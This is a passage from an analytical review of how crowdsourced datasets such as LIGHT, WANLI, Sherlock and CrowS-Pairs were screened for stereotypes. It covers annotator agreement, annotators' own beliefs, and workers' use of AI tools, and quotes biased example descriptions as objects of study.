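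Workers mentioned race more often for Asian people than for any other group, and more often for black men than for white people or Latino men. The researchers conclude that workers treat white people as the default, as van Miltenburg had found in Flickr30k. Their figures support this for Asian people and black men, but not for Latino people, whose race came up about as rarely as that of white people. Workers gave fewer opinions about black men than about black, Latina or white women. They were less likely to mention age or gender for Asian women than for most other groups, and more likely to mention the shape of their features.

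The clothes, pose and background were the same, so these differences must have come from the people's appearance and how workers interpreted it. But appearance includes more than race and gender, and the researchers did not examine the effect of attractiveness.

The tags did not show the same pattern as in 2018. Mentions of traits and emotions did not differ significantly between groups. White American men used at least one abstract tag for 48% of the white men they described and 82% of the white women, so if anything they were more abstract about women. That comparison is based on only 286 sets of tags across eight groups. The portraits also showed no occupation, so the people in them could not fit or violate expectations about, for example, who is usually a firefighter. The safer conclusion seems to be that workers describe groups differently, not that they always describe white men more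 abstractly.

American workers made race their first tag for 15% of Asian men and 12% of Asian women, compared with 5% of white men and 2% of white women. Guesses about character and mood mostly came later, as workers ran out of obvious things to say. Otterbacher and colleagues therefore suggest asking for fewer tags, or for a set number of each type, such as two concrete observations and two demographic characteristics. This might keep workers from writing some biased descriptions, though the researchers did not test it.

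### Comparing answers across a crowd

Screening one item at a time would let through nearly all of these tags, because the bias is in the pattern across them.

Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues (2024), in *A Crowdsourcing Approach for Identifying Potential Stereotypes in the Collected Data*, propose looking for stereotyped tagging across the crowd while the data is being collected. Workers add free tags to photographs of people and also answer questions with a fixed set of answers. The dataset's builders then use both kinds of response together to look for stereotypes.

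The fixed answers could reveal assumptions that most workers might never mention in their free tags. Suppose 200 workers tag photographs of a heavier man and a thinner man sitting in identical chairs, and also choose whether each man looks "active", "inactive" or "impossible to tell". If 120 workers choose "inactive" for the heavier man and 30 do so for the thinner one, many of them share an assumption about weight, since both men are sitting in the same kind of chair. The builders can then check which free tags those workers wrote. They might find "relaxed" and "sofa", which no annotator would flag.

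Christoforou and colleagues report that their approach can detect potentially harmful crowd behaviour and assess how far tags align with stereotypical beliefs about gender, age and body weight. They also discuss applying it to existing datasets with similar characteristics. Builders must still decide what to delete, which is harder than detection. In the invented example, no single use of "relaxed" is a problem, so builders might do better to change the task or collect more tags than to discard items.

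The method also depends on asking the right questions. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, argue from four studies with 1,470 participants that open-ended answers add to what rating scales show about stereotypes. For example, people may rate both doctors and nurses as warm and competent, but think first of warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. A builder could ask a crowd which stereotypes to test for, as Hu and Strout did. Their workers made 450 suggestions, which an algorithm grouped into 37 clusters, but some clusters were too broad to turn into a question, such as one that covered all the stereotypes about Americans, including African Americans. The closed-ended questions should probably also come after the free tags, so that the questions don't suggest stereotypes to workers.

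### Longer texts and AI-assisted workers

The descriptions in the 2018 experiment averaged 16 to 18 words, and the tags were even shorter, so neither shows much about how a worker would write a character or a conversation. Beukeboom notes that few studies examine stereotypes in freely written language, because most experiments use single sentences written by the researchers. In a longer text, a writer can begin with what one person did and end with a claim about the whole group. *Linguistic Bias in Collaboratively Produced Biographies* found that biographies on the film site IMDb used more abstract, subjective language about white actors than about other actors. This resembles the 2018 result, but the actors had different careers, so the comparison is much less controlled.

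The workforce has also changed since 2019, because many workers now use AI tools to write. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. Based on copying and pasting and on participants' own admissions, they suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific had used AI, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk, the platform Otterbacher had used in 2018. They could not confirm individual cases. Across the surveys that allowed pasting, the suspected AI answers to one open question were longer than the others, with a median of 31 words against 12, and more similar to one another.

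Researchers sometimes keep AI-written crowd responses in their data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds, 38 of them to train models. Forty-four had noticed AI-written responses. Of those 44, 57% had excluded such responses, but 14% had kept them without any special treatment.

AI assistance could also make crowdsourced text less insulting. In *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, Zulkey (2024) reports on a comparison between AI-generated answers and answers people wrote before ChatGPT. The people used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, while the AI answers were more neutral and abstract. If workers' AI-assisted descriptions resemble those AI answers, annotators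 will find fewer openly demeaning items to flag.

Subtler associations may remain, as they did when language models recreated part of SNLI. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, found that more abstract words and phrases had more masculine associations in all 12 language models they examined, though the link was weak, with an average correlation of 0.17. It also appeared in word-association tests of both people and language models. The study measured associations between words rather than descriptions of people, and none of the recent studies repeated Otterbacher's experiments with workers who use AI.

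Anyone who compares how crowd workers describe photographs of different groups will have to record which descriptions had AI help. AI text tends to be more abstract than human text, so if more AI-assisted workers happened to describe one group's photographs, that group's descriptions would tend to be more abstract even if the workers had no bias.

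## Dataset builders' records of their own screening

Some dataset teams have published records of their own screening, including how many items annotators flagged and what the team then removed. Unlike audits and experiments, which suggest what a screen might find, these records describe screens that were actually used. Their main weakness is that a team has little reason to count the biased items its annotators missed. The Facebook researchers who reviewed LIGHT are a partial exception, because they also published descriptions they considered biased but nobody had flagged.

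### What LIGHT's annotators let through

Dinan and colleagues chose LIGHT because it was the most male-dominated of the six dialogue datasets they compared. In LIGHT, 73% of gendered words, such as "king" or "she", were male, compared with 70% in conversations from Reddit and 50% in ConvAI2, another dataset in which people talk as assigned characters.

Workers wrote a short first-person description of each of LIGHT's 1,877 characters, and annotators could tell the gender of 417 characters from it. Of these, 258 were male and 159 female, a ratio of 1.6 to one. The descriptions also contained 1,238 references to men and 439 to women. Dinan and colleagues take this as a sign that many characters are defined by their relationships to men, but the totals alone can't establish that, because a knight who serves his king counts the same as a wife who cooks for her husband.

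At least one of the three annotators flagged just over 2% of the descriptions, or about 40 if they reviewed them all.

Nobody flagged the descriptions of a daughter who says "I spend most of my time doing household chores", a farmer's wife who apologizes for her looks and adds that her husband "only seems to stay with me out of duty", or a mother of eight who is overwhelmed by her children's needs but always smiling. In the preprint, Dinan and colleagues also listed a "shady lady" who sells sex in a tavern and is falling ill with syphilis.

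Some of the descriptions look more biased next to a male counterpart's than they do alone. Farmer Bob's wife says that she likes caring for the animals and helps Farmer Bob every day. Farmer Bob says that he was born in a poor village and loves being close to the earth. An annotator who read only her description would see a contented farm worker, but one who read both could see that she has no name of her own and that her description is partly about him, though his never mentions her.

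The wording of the question may explain some of the other misses. Annotators had to judge offensiveness first, so someone who recognized the daughter's chores as a stereotype but did not find them offensive had no obvious way to record the stereotype. Annotators may also have accepted some stereotypes as part of a medieval setting.

The researchers acknowledge that others may disagree with them about particular descriptions. For example, they write that a line about a girl who regularly cleans and cooks dinner strikes them as sexist, but that others might not notice it. They also did not count how many of the unflagged descriptions they considered biased, so their examples show that the screen missed some stereotypes, but not how many.

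### From descriptions to conversations

Dinan and colleagues conclude that biased descriptions often lead workers to write even more biased conversations. In their main example, a wife's description says that her family married her off and that she spends her days cooking and cleaning for her husband. In the resulting conversation, she talks to a merchant almost entirely about dust and cleaning, and he tells her that they should both do their jobs. The researchers suggest that reading a stereotype may have primed the workers to write more of the same. This is plausible, but they did not compare conversations based on biased descriptions with conversations based on neutral ones.

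The three annotators reviewed the descriptions but not the conversations, so the screen would not catch stereotyped lines that a worker wrote for a character whose description was acceptable. In one conversation the queen says she spends her days doing embroidery and talking with the ladies, and in another a character admires a "sultry wench with fire in her eyes".

An automatic classifier later rated 13% of the human replies in LIGHT's test set as offensive. Annotators had flagged only 2% of descriptions, but the two figures measure different things. The classifier may have counted some of the characters' threats to slit each other's throats as offensive, but it probably would not have counted a stereotyped remark about embroidery.

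The researchers removed conversations as well as descriptions, but their two accounts differ on which conversations. In the published version, they write that they removed the flagged descriptions and "their resulting dialogues", which suggests every conversation with a flagged character. In the preprint, they refer to the dialogues "between these personas", which could mean only those in which both characters were flagged. If 2% of characters are flagged and workers are paired at random, the first rule removes about 4% of conversations and the second about one in 2,500. Under the second rule, nearly everything workers wrote in the voice of a flagged character would still be in the data.

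Neither rule could do much to correct the shortage of women. If the character counts date from before the review and all 40 or so flagged characters were male, removing them would leave 218 male characters and 159 female ones, still a ratio of 1.4 to one. If instead 20 of the flagged characters were women and the rest had no stated gender, the ratio of male to female characters would rise from 1.6 to 1.9. A screen for sexist descriptions could easily raise the ratio this way, since many sexist descriptions are of women.

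### Whether the models learned from the screened data

The researchers trained five models: a baseline, one for each of three remedies, and one that combined all three. The main results don't test the effect of the screen, because they don't compare a model trained with the flagged items to one trained without them.

Both versions of the paper also leave it unclear whether the baseline was trained on the data from before or after the flagged items were removed. Dinan and colleagues say that they trained it only on "original LIGHT", which could mean the data as workers first wrote it or the reviewed data without the researchers' later additions. The documentation they released with the data describes a switch for each of the three remedies, but none for restoring or leaving out the flagged descriptions.

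If the baseline was trained on the flagged items and the other models weren't, screening might account for a little of the improvement attributed to the remedies. If all five models were trained on the reviewed data, the baseline shows how much bias remained after screening.

### What the baseline wrote

All five models learned from about 2.2 billion examples of Reddit conversation before they were trained on LIGHT. To test them, the researchers gave each model part of a conversation and compared its reply with the one a human had written. They sorted the human replies by whether they contained no gendered words (61%), only male words (27%), only female words (8%) or both (5%).

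When the human reply contained only female words, 78% of the baseline's gendered words were male. In one conversation, after a character introduced herself as Abigail, the baseline replied "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom." Across the four groups, the male share ranged from 78% to 90%, compared with 73% in LIGHT's training data, so the researchers concluded that the model had amplified the bias.

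The model's skew toward male words probably came from Reddit as well as LIGHT. The full results include a model trained on Reddit but not on LIGHT. When the human reply had no gendered words, 74% of that model's gendered words were male, and training on LIGHT raised this to 88%. When the human reply had only female words, the figure rose from 53% to 78%. LIGHT apparently made the model's language considerably more male, but the language was already skewed, so even a perfect screen of LIGHT would not have removed the skew from Reddit.

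The amplification also proved hard to reproduce. Eaton and Naghavi (2022), in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, repeated the training with settings from one of the original researchers. However, they processed fewer examples at a time because of limited memory, and they divided the data into training and test sets themselves. When the human reply had only female gendered words, 42% of the baseline's gendered words were male, compared with 78% in the original. When the human reply had only male ones, 52% were male, compared with 90% in the original.

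Eaton and Naghavi still conclude that their results support the original claims, because those claims were about the remedies and the main trends were the same. But the male shares they report for their baseline are well below the 73% in LIGHT, which is the opposite of amplification. If two teams can train what is meant to be the same model and get results 36 percentage points apart, a single comparison of a screened and an unscreened dataset could easily mislead. Removing 2% of the descriptions would probably have a much smaller effect than that.

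### The three remedies

The first remedy was counterfactual data augmentation, which copies conversations and swaps gendered words using a list of word pairs. A copy of the wife's conversation would have a husband who cooks and cleans. This counterexample weakens the pattern, although the stereotype remains in the original. The method depends on the list, which did not include "hag" or "wench", though both are common in LIGHT. Automatic swaps can also produce ungrammatical sentences.

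For the second remedy, the researchers had people write new data. Annotators changed the gender of existing characters by hand, turning a king into a queen, for example. Other workers invented new characters and wrote three times as many male characters as female ones. That ratio is more lopsided than the original 1.6 to one, though the two groups had different tasks.

After the researchers left out the male characters from that batch, the enlarged collection had 646 female characters and 608 male ones. Workers then wrote 507 new conversations, more of them with female characters, which added about 6% to the original dataset. The researchers told the workers to assume that men and women in the fantasy world were socially, economically and politically equal.

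The third remedy changed the training method. The researchers added a label to each conversation showing which of the four groups the next human reply belonged to, so the model could learn to connect the label with the use of gendered words. Someone who uses the trained model can choose the label, such as the one for no gendered words.

The table shows the percentage of each model's gendered words that were male. The last column is an F1 score, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the wording of each model's replies overlaps with that of the human replies.

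| Model | Human reply had no gendered words | Only male words | Only female words | Both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 90% | 78% | 80% | 11.4 |
| Swapped copies | 71% | 69% | 56% | 58% | 11.6 |
| New data | 82% | 86% | 72% | 87% | 10.4 |
| Labels | 69% | 98% | 3% | 46% | 11.4 |
| All three | 64% | 98% | 7% | 51% | 12.0 |

The swapped copies reduced the male share in every group but did not bring it to 50%, perhaps because of the gaps in the word list or what the model had learned from Reddit. The model also used fewer gendered words overall.

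The new data had a much smaller effect, lowering the male share by four to six points in three groups and raising it in the fourth. Dinan and colleagues write that every method improved on the baseline in male share, number of gendered words and F1, but in their full results the model with the new data used more gendered words than the baseline in all four groups, and its F1 score was a point lower. This is discouraging for screening, because if adding 6% of carefully balanced conversations changed the model so little, removing the conversations of about 2% of the characters might change it even less. The comparison is rough, since the flagged text may have been much worse than average.

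The labels appear to work best, but the test gave the labelled models an advantage, as Dinan and colleagues say. When the human reply had only female words, the model received a label specifying female words and no male ones, so it is not surprising that its male share fell to 3%. The results do show that users can control how many gendered words a model writes, which Eaton and Naghavi also found. But a system talking to a real person has no human reply to take the label from, so the right label has to come from another source.

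None of these figures measures stereotypes directly. A model that writes equally often about men and women could still have all the women do the cleaning. The classifier labelled 10.4% of the combined model's replies offensive, compared with 14.3% of the baseline's and 13% of the human replies. But it was trained to detect offensive language, so it could miss stereotypes like the daughter's chores, which nobody had flagged as offensive.

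### Asking about gender instead of bias

The researchers also asked people to compare conversations with the baseline and the combined model, which they had set to avoid gendered words. They collected 100 conversations for each method. They first planned to ask which conversation was more biased, but found it more effective to ask evaluators to predict the speaker's gender. Evaluators found the speaker's gender harder to predict for the combined model, and they rated its conversations as engaging as the baseline's.

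This was a study of model output, but the finding may be useful for screening. People can disagree about what counts as sexist, but they can guess a character's gender without a definition, and researchers can look for patterns in the guesses. A team might hide a character's name and pronouns and ask annotators whether the character is a man or a woman. If nearly everyone guesses "woman" for a character who cooks, cleans and worries about appearance, the team has found a stereotype that annotators would not have flagged if asked to look for "offensive" text.

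A guess in answer to such a question can be right for harmless reasons, for example because a character mentions giving birth. The question also wouldn't catch an insult that could apply to anyone. Dinan and colleagues give no figures for the direct question about bias, so it is unclear how much better the indirect one worked.

### Discards and repairs in WANLI

In WANLI, GPT-3 wrote each sentence pair by imitating examples from MNLI. Automatic filters then removed copies and badly formed pairs, and kept the pairs that were hardest for an existing model to classify. None of these filters checked for offensive content, so the crowd workers who reviewed the pairs were the only check for it.

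Two workers reviewed each of the 118,724 pairs, and either could discard a pair. After their review, 107,885 remained. The 10,839 discards include both offensive and low-quality pairs, and the total doesn't show how often the two workers agreed. The average worker discarded about 9% of pairs if the two always discarded the same ones, or about 4.6% if they never did, in which case the second reviewer doubled the number of pairs removed. Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60, but it covers only pairs that both workers kept and left unchanged, so it doesn't show how often they agreed on discards.

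Workers could also repair a pair instead of discarding it. One worker was enough to discard a pair, but the team kept a repair only if both workers had made one. If GPT-3 wrote "The lady doctor was surprisingly competent" and one worker deleted "lady" and "surprisingly" while the other saw nothing wrong, the original sentence would go into the dataset. The on-screen instructions may have encouraged such cases, since they reserved the discard button for pairs that needed a great deal of revision.

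Liu and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, because they had noticed that workers who revised freely tended to simplify the sentences and bring back the predictable patterns the project was trying to avoid. Of the pairs in the dataset, 3.5% were revised. But a team that hopes to remove biased wording through revision would probably want to look at the revisions that only one worker made.

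Only 62 workers contributed to the final dataset, so each would have reviewed nearly 4,000 pairs on average. Having so few workers probably made the work more consistent, especially since the researchers sent them individual feedback, but it also meant that a few dozen people in the United States decided what counted as offensive.

WANLI also has a bias that appears only across the dataset as a whole, so no reviewer could have seen it. Liu and colleagues used software to find the places mentioned in WANLI and match them to countries. The United States accounted for 46% of the mentions, compared with 26% in MNLI, and Europe and North America together accounted for 79%, compared with 71%. The researchers also think that text partly written by language models probably reflects social biases that their tests, which measured accuracy, did not capture.

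### A bias test of a model trained on WANLI

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022), another team later tested a WANLI-trained model for one such bias. They used about two million sentence pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The first sentence doesn't say whether the doctor is a man, so the correct answer is always neutral. The score is the percentage of neutral answers, and a higher score is supposed to mean less bias.

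The model trained on WANLI scored 16.8%, so it drew an unjustified conclusion about five times out of six. A shortage of neutral examples is unlikely to be the reason, because they made up 48% of WANLI's training set.

Selvam and colleagues then changed the sentences in small ways that should not have affected the answers. In one version they added a clause to both sentences, as in "The doctor, who came in the afternoon, bought a coat". In another they negated the verbs, so that neither the doctor nor the man bought a bagel. The table shows the percentage of neutral answers.

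| Model | Original sentences | Added clause | Negative verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large trained on WANLI | 16.8% | 15.7% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa-base trained on SNLI | 15.3% | 30.3% | 20.0% |
| ELMo-based model | 41.6% | 40.4% | 13.4% |
| ALBERT | 44.8% | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 51.3% | 60.8% | 62.6% |

On the original sentences, the WANLI model did slightly better than the one trained on SNLI, whose sentences no one had screened for offence. When the sentences had an added clause or a negative verb, the WANLI model scored only about half as high as the SNLI model. A team using this test to find the less biased dataset could get either answer, depending on small changes in wording. Readers also need to check the direction of the scale, because Selvam and colleagues describe the ELMo-based model's fall from 41.6% to 13.4% as a reduction in measured bias, although by their definition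 a lower score means more bias.

The test may not measure stereotypes at all. A model that concluded both that the doctor was a man and that the doctor was a woman would score zero, although it treated the two alike. The score mainly reflects how readily a model treats two sentences as being about the same person. WANLI's guidelines may have influenced this. Under them, workers were to assume that two expressions meant the same thing when there was reasonable evidence, for example that "the building" in the second sentence was "the music building" in the first. Workers were also supposed to avoid assuming too much, but one who pictures doctors as men might still match "the doctor" with "the man" more readily than with "the woman".

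The discard button was not designed to remove such pairs. "The doctor bought a bagel" is not offensive, and any bias would lie in the pair's label rather than its text. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well the reviewers caught offensive sentences. We also can't tell from it whether their work made the model less biased, because no one tested a model trained on WANLI with the discarded pairs left in.

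### Sherlock, where guessing was the task

The builders of some datasets want workers to make the kind of guesses that screening is meant to remove. For *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (2022), Hessel, Hwang and colleagues collected 363,000 guesses about 103,000 Flickr photographs and film stills. Workers marked a clue in each image, such as people wearing name tags, and wrote what it suggested, such as that the people didn't know each other. The instructions encouraged workers to think beyond what they could literally see. Workers rated 31% of their guesses as definitely right, 51% as likely and 18% as possible.

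The risk of stereotyping appeared as early as the qualifying round, when the researchers asked 70 workers to describe a bedroom with action figures on the bed. Many said the room probably belonged to a boy, citing the action figures.

Other workers later checked 17,000 of the clues and guesses, three workers to each, and judged 97.5% reasonable for the image. However, most workers who guessed that a bedroom was a boy's would presumably have accepted the same guess from someone else. Such a check can remove careless answers but may favour common assumptions over unusual ones.

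The researchers also checked for social bias by closely reading 250 random guesses, looking for references to protected characteristics, such as gender and nationality, and for offensive or sexual content. They found nothing specific of this kind in 243. The other seven included one guess about the gender of an object's owner, one about a person's race based on the logo on a sweater, and one comment on swimwear and gender.

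A rate of seven in 250 would come to about 10,000 guesses across the whole dataset, though the sample was so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4,000 to 20,000. The researchers did not count the most common assumption, calling someone "he" or "she" based on appearance. Only 36% of the clues in another sample concerned people, so the rate would probably be higher in a dataset entirely about people.

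For the second check, the researchers ran 30,000 samples through Perspective, an automatic tool that rates toxicity, and read the 150 it rated most toxic. About 89% were false alarms, such as "a dirty spoon". The other 17 included six that stigmatized someone's weight, six with sexualized content and one that singled out a person for clothes not traditionally worn by their gender.

The sample of 30,000 contains at least 17 problems, but the total is unknown because nobody read the other 29,850 for this check. The close reading suggests that the tool missed a great deal. At a rate of seven in 250, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 840 guesses of the kind the researchers were looking for. Many of these would be mild, and the two checks did not have exactly the same aim. Still, a tool that detects rude language is unlikely to flag a polite guess about who owns some action figures.

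One instruction may have led workers to guess more. To protect people's privacy, Hessel and colleagues told workers not to name anyone and to use general terms such as "student", "old man" or "engineer". This is a sensible precaution with photographs of real people, but a worker usually can't see that someone is an engineer and has to infer it from clothes, surroundings or the kind of person they expect an engineer to be.

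The researchers did delete about 3% of the data, but they did so because a few workers had misused the collection form. They say early experiments showed no significant effect on the models' performance, though they measured how well the models matched guesses to images, not whether the models were biased.

The dataset's builders address the stereotypes mainly through advice about how to use the data. They say they do not endorse the guesses, and they oppose uses that could perpetuate biases. They also suggest that the assumptions are valuable for studying what people might conclude from emotionally manipulative posts online. Removing the stereotyped guesses would make the dataset less suitable for that purpose, because it would no longer reflect everything people assume.

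## Studies of annotators as judges of stereotypes

Dataset builders' records show which items annotators flagged, but not whether other annotators would have flagged the same ones. To find out, researchers give the same text to many people and compare their answers, and sometimes their beliefs and backgrounds. Most of these studies used social media posts and asked about hate speech or offensiveness, which are probably easier to recognize than a polite stereotype in a caption.

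### How far annotators agree

Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Annotators who screen text often agree by chance because most items are harmless. Suppose two annotators each flag five of 100 captions, and only two captions are on both lists. They agree on 94 captions, but two people who each flagged five at random would agree on about 90, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.37.

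Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. For *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of bias in language models for Bangladesh, native annotators judged which group each stereotype pointed to. In the English version, 90% of the labels for stereotypes about mental health named the intended group, yet kappa was 0.02. The researchers therefore relied mainly on Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that is less sensitive to lopsided answers.

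Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, report two agreement figures for hate speech labels on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen trained research assistants labelled the posts, with at least three reading each one. Their kappa was 0.23, but a version that adjusts for the uneven mix of labels gave 0.67. The same labels can look unreliable or fairly reliable depending on the measure, so a single agreement figure means little unless the team also reports how common the flagged items were.

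Discussion can improve agreement between annotators. In *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), three annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on 50 examples of stereotypes, after several rounds in which the researchers used disagreements to refine the guidelines. But the improvement may not extend to new annotators. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators agreed 66% of the time on whether a text was stigmatizing. In a round with a new annotator, agreement fell to 39%, mainly because the newcomer disagreed with both the others. Some of the agreement within a small team may come from conventions its members worked out together, and crowd workers who never meet can't develop these.

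### Annotators' own stereotypes

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested whether people's stereotypes affect how they label text. They recruited 1,228 American adults and excluded 371 who failed comprehension checks. The remaining 857 rated a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. The researchers measured perceived warmth with ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and violence, and perceived competence with a single rating of intelligence. Participants then read a definition of hate speech and applied it to 56 Gab posts, seven about each group.

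Participants labelled about 3% more posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point they gave the group for competence, on a scale of one to eight. At that rate, if someone who gave a group the lowest score labelled four of the seven posts about it as hateful, someone who gave it the highest score would label about five. Each extra point also lowered the odds of disagreeing with other participants by about 25%. Participants' ratings of a group's warmth made no clear difference.

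The researchers suggest that people tend to overlook attacks on groups they consider incompetent. If so, screening would be less reliable, because the annotators who believe a stereotype would be among the least likely to flag it. But the study can't show that the stereotypes caused the labels, because dislike of immigrants, for example, could lead someone both to rate them as unintelligent and to tolerate hostility towards them. The researchers also chose posts on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary text.

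The researchers next examined the errors of classifiers trained on such labels. They trained versions of BERT on labels from the research assistants, not the 857 participants, so this part doesn't show the participants' stereotypes passing into a model. They estimated how each group is stereotyped in language generally by measuring how closely its name is associated with words for warmth and competence in English text. They had not measured the assistants' own beliefs.

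The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores, and the classifiers made more mistakes about those groups. They labelled more harmless posts as hateful and missed more hateful ones. For example, the classifiers labelled every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" as hateful, but rarely made this mistake with "Buddhist".

A mistake here means a classifier label that differs from the assistants' majority vote. If most of the assistants shared a prejudice and the classifier learned it, the researchers would have counted the resulting labels as correct. Some of the mistakes may also have come from BERT's pretraining text.

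### Beliefs and backgrounds

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", were hostile to Black people but contained no swearing. Five were in African American English, and five contained swearing not aimed at any group. The workers then answered questions about their attitudes.

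The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes correlated with the racism ratings of the anti-Black posts. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative correlation means that people who scored higher on the attitude tended to rate the posts as less racist.

| Worker's attitude | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
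| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |

The workers' race mattered much less. Black workers rated the posts slightly more offensive than white workers did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly. Recruiting annotators of different races therefore does not guarantee a good mix of beliefs.

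Workers with stronger racist beliefs were also slightly more likely to rate the posts in African American English as racist (a correlation of 0.09). In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts, and conservative workers rated posts in this dialect as more offensive and more racist. The same annotator might therefore miss text that demeans Black people and flag harmless text in a dialect many of them speak.

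Sap and colleagues also compared the workers' ratings with scores from Perspective, the toxicity tool that the Sherlock researchers used. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from workers with stronger racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those from other workers. The difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual threshold.

Demographic differences also appear in larger datasets. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) examined comments from Wikipedia discussions, each labelled by about ten crowd workers. The table shows the percentage of labels that were "toxic", counting only comments labelled by people from both groups being compared.

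| Comparison | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 12.1% | 16.4% |
| Under 30 and over 30 | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Without and with a bachelor's degree | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Non-native and native English speakers | 11.8% | 16.9% |

When the researchers analysed all four characteristics together, gender, age and language were still related to how people labelled comments in most tests, but education was not. If annotators screening text differed as much as these did, a team of native speakers would flag over 40% more items than a team of non-native speakers, even with the same instructions.

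Not every dataset shows this pattern. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed offensiveness ratings from the POPQUORN dataset, considering features of both the text and the annotators. Of the seven effects that held up, five were features of the text, such as the number of hateful or vulgar words, and two were combinations of a textual feature with an annotator characteristic. No annotator characteristic mattered on its own. It is therefore plausible that who reads the text matters mainly for certain kinds of text, which could well include subtle stereotypes.

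Outsiders often can't check the annotators' backgrounds. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, more than half of the datasets give no information about annotators' demographics, and only three report their political leanings.

### When workers write stereotypes on purpose

Most people who write captions or characters are not trying to stereotype anyone, so nobody knows how many stereotypes a screen should find in their text. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to write stereotypes on purpose and other workers to check them. They were building a test of bias in language models, but their results also suggest how well crowd workers recognize stereotypes.

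Each item is a pair of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same claim about people who live in mansions. The first sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group or, in about 15% of pairs, contradicts one. For each pair, five other workers marked each sentence as a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or neither, confirmed that only the group had changed, and chose a type of bias, such as race or age.

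The team accepted a pair if at least three of six people considered it valid. The writer counted as one of the six, so approval from two of the five checkers was enough. The team also rejected pairs if the people who approved them couldn't agree on the type of bias. Of 2,000 pairs, the team removed 490 at this stage and two more later, leaving 1,508. On average, the six people agreed 80.9% of the time on whether a pair was valid.

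A quarter of the pairs therefore failed a lenient test, even though every writer had tried to use a stereotype. Some of the 490 probably failed because too many words had changed, or because the writer had not produced a recognizable stereotype. Still, the checkers had help that annotators screening text usually lack. They were asked explicitly about stereotypes, and they could see from the second sentence which words to think about.

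Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined a random sample of 100 pairs that had passed and judged only 3% to be free of flaws. Many flaws were typing errors or awkward wording, which make a pair a poor test for a model but don't mean that the stereotype is absent. Other pairs contained no meaningful stereotype. One was about betting on a Scottish or an American horse, another was about a child in first or eighth grade who enjoyed a pirate ship, and a third was about a construction worker whose wheelbarrow or wheelchair got stuck in gravel.

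The checkers may have approved such pairs because they expected to find stereotypes. In an ordinary screen, nearly all the text is harmless, so annotators may come to expect no stereotypes and miss those that are there. A team could test for this by mixing in items it knows to be stereotyped and counting how many the annotators flag.

Asking annotators more specific questions might also help. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, argue that confirming the presence of a stereotype is not enough. They had an expert correct or remove faulty gender items in CrowS-Pairs and in StereoSet, a similar crowdsourced test. Two other annotators checked a sample against a list of specific flaws, and their average kappa with the expert was 0.69.

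The two tests also covered different stereotypes. StereoSet was mostly about personality, for example that men are brutes, while CrowS-Pairs was more about behaviour, for example that wives should wash the dishes. Models' bias scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.33. Correcting the items raised the correlation to 0.45, and also balancing the kinds of stereotype raised it to 0.67. Two screens could similarly remove the same number of items but different stereotypes, if annotators in one flagged mostly insults about personality and those in the other flagged mostly domestic roles.

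### Asking a crowd what to look for

Hu and Strout turned to a crowd because the people who design a screen may be unaware of some stereotypes. They received answers from 174 people to their first form, which asked respondents to choose a category for each suggestion from a menu. The second form had no menu and received answers from 148 people. Hu and Strout sorted the 407 suggestions from this form that were clear enough to classify.

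| Category | With the menu | Without the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 212 (41%) | 105 (26%) |
| Race | 170 (33%) | 157 (39%) |
| Class | 115 (22%) | 25 (6%) |
| Other | 25 (5%) | 120 (29%) |

As "other" rose, suggestions about class fell, which may be because people had thought about class mainly when the menu mentioned it. If so, a menu can also help annotators notice stereotypes in the categories it lists. But the second form also gave five examples of obvious stereotypes to avoid, most about race or religion, and these may have affected the answers too.

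Many of the suggestions under "other" were useless, such as "Waiting in line for coffee". The better ones concerned sexuality and disability, and one person described a left-handed worker being scolded for using machinery incorrectly. Some people suggested stereotypes that the instructions had told them to avoid.

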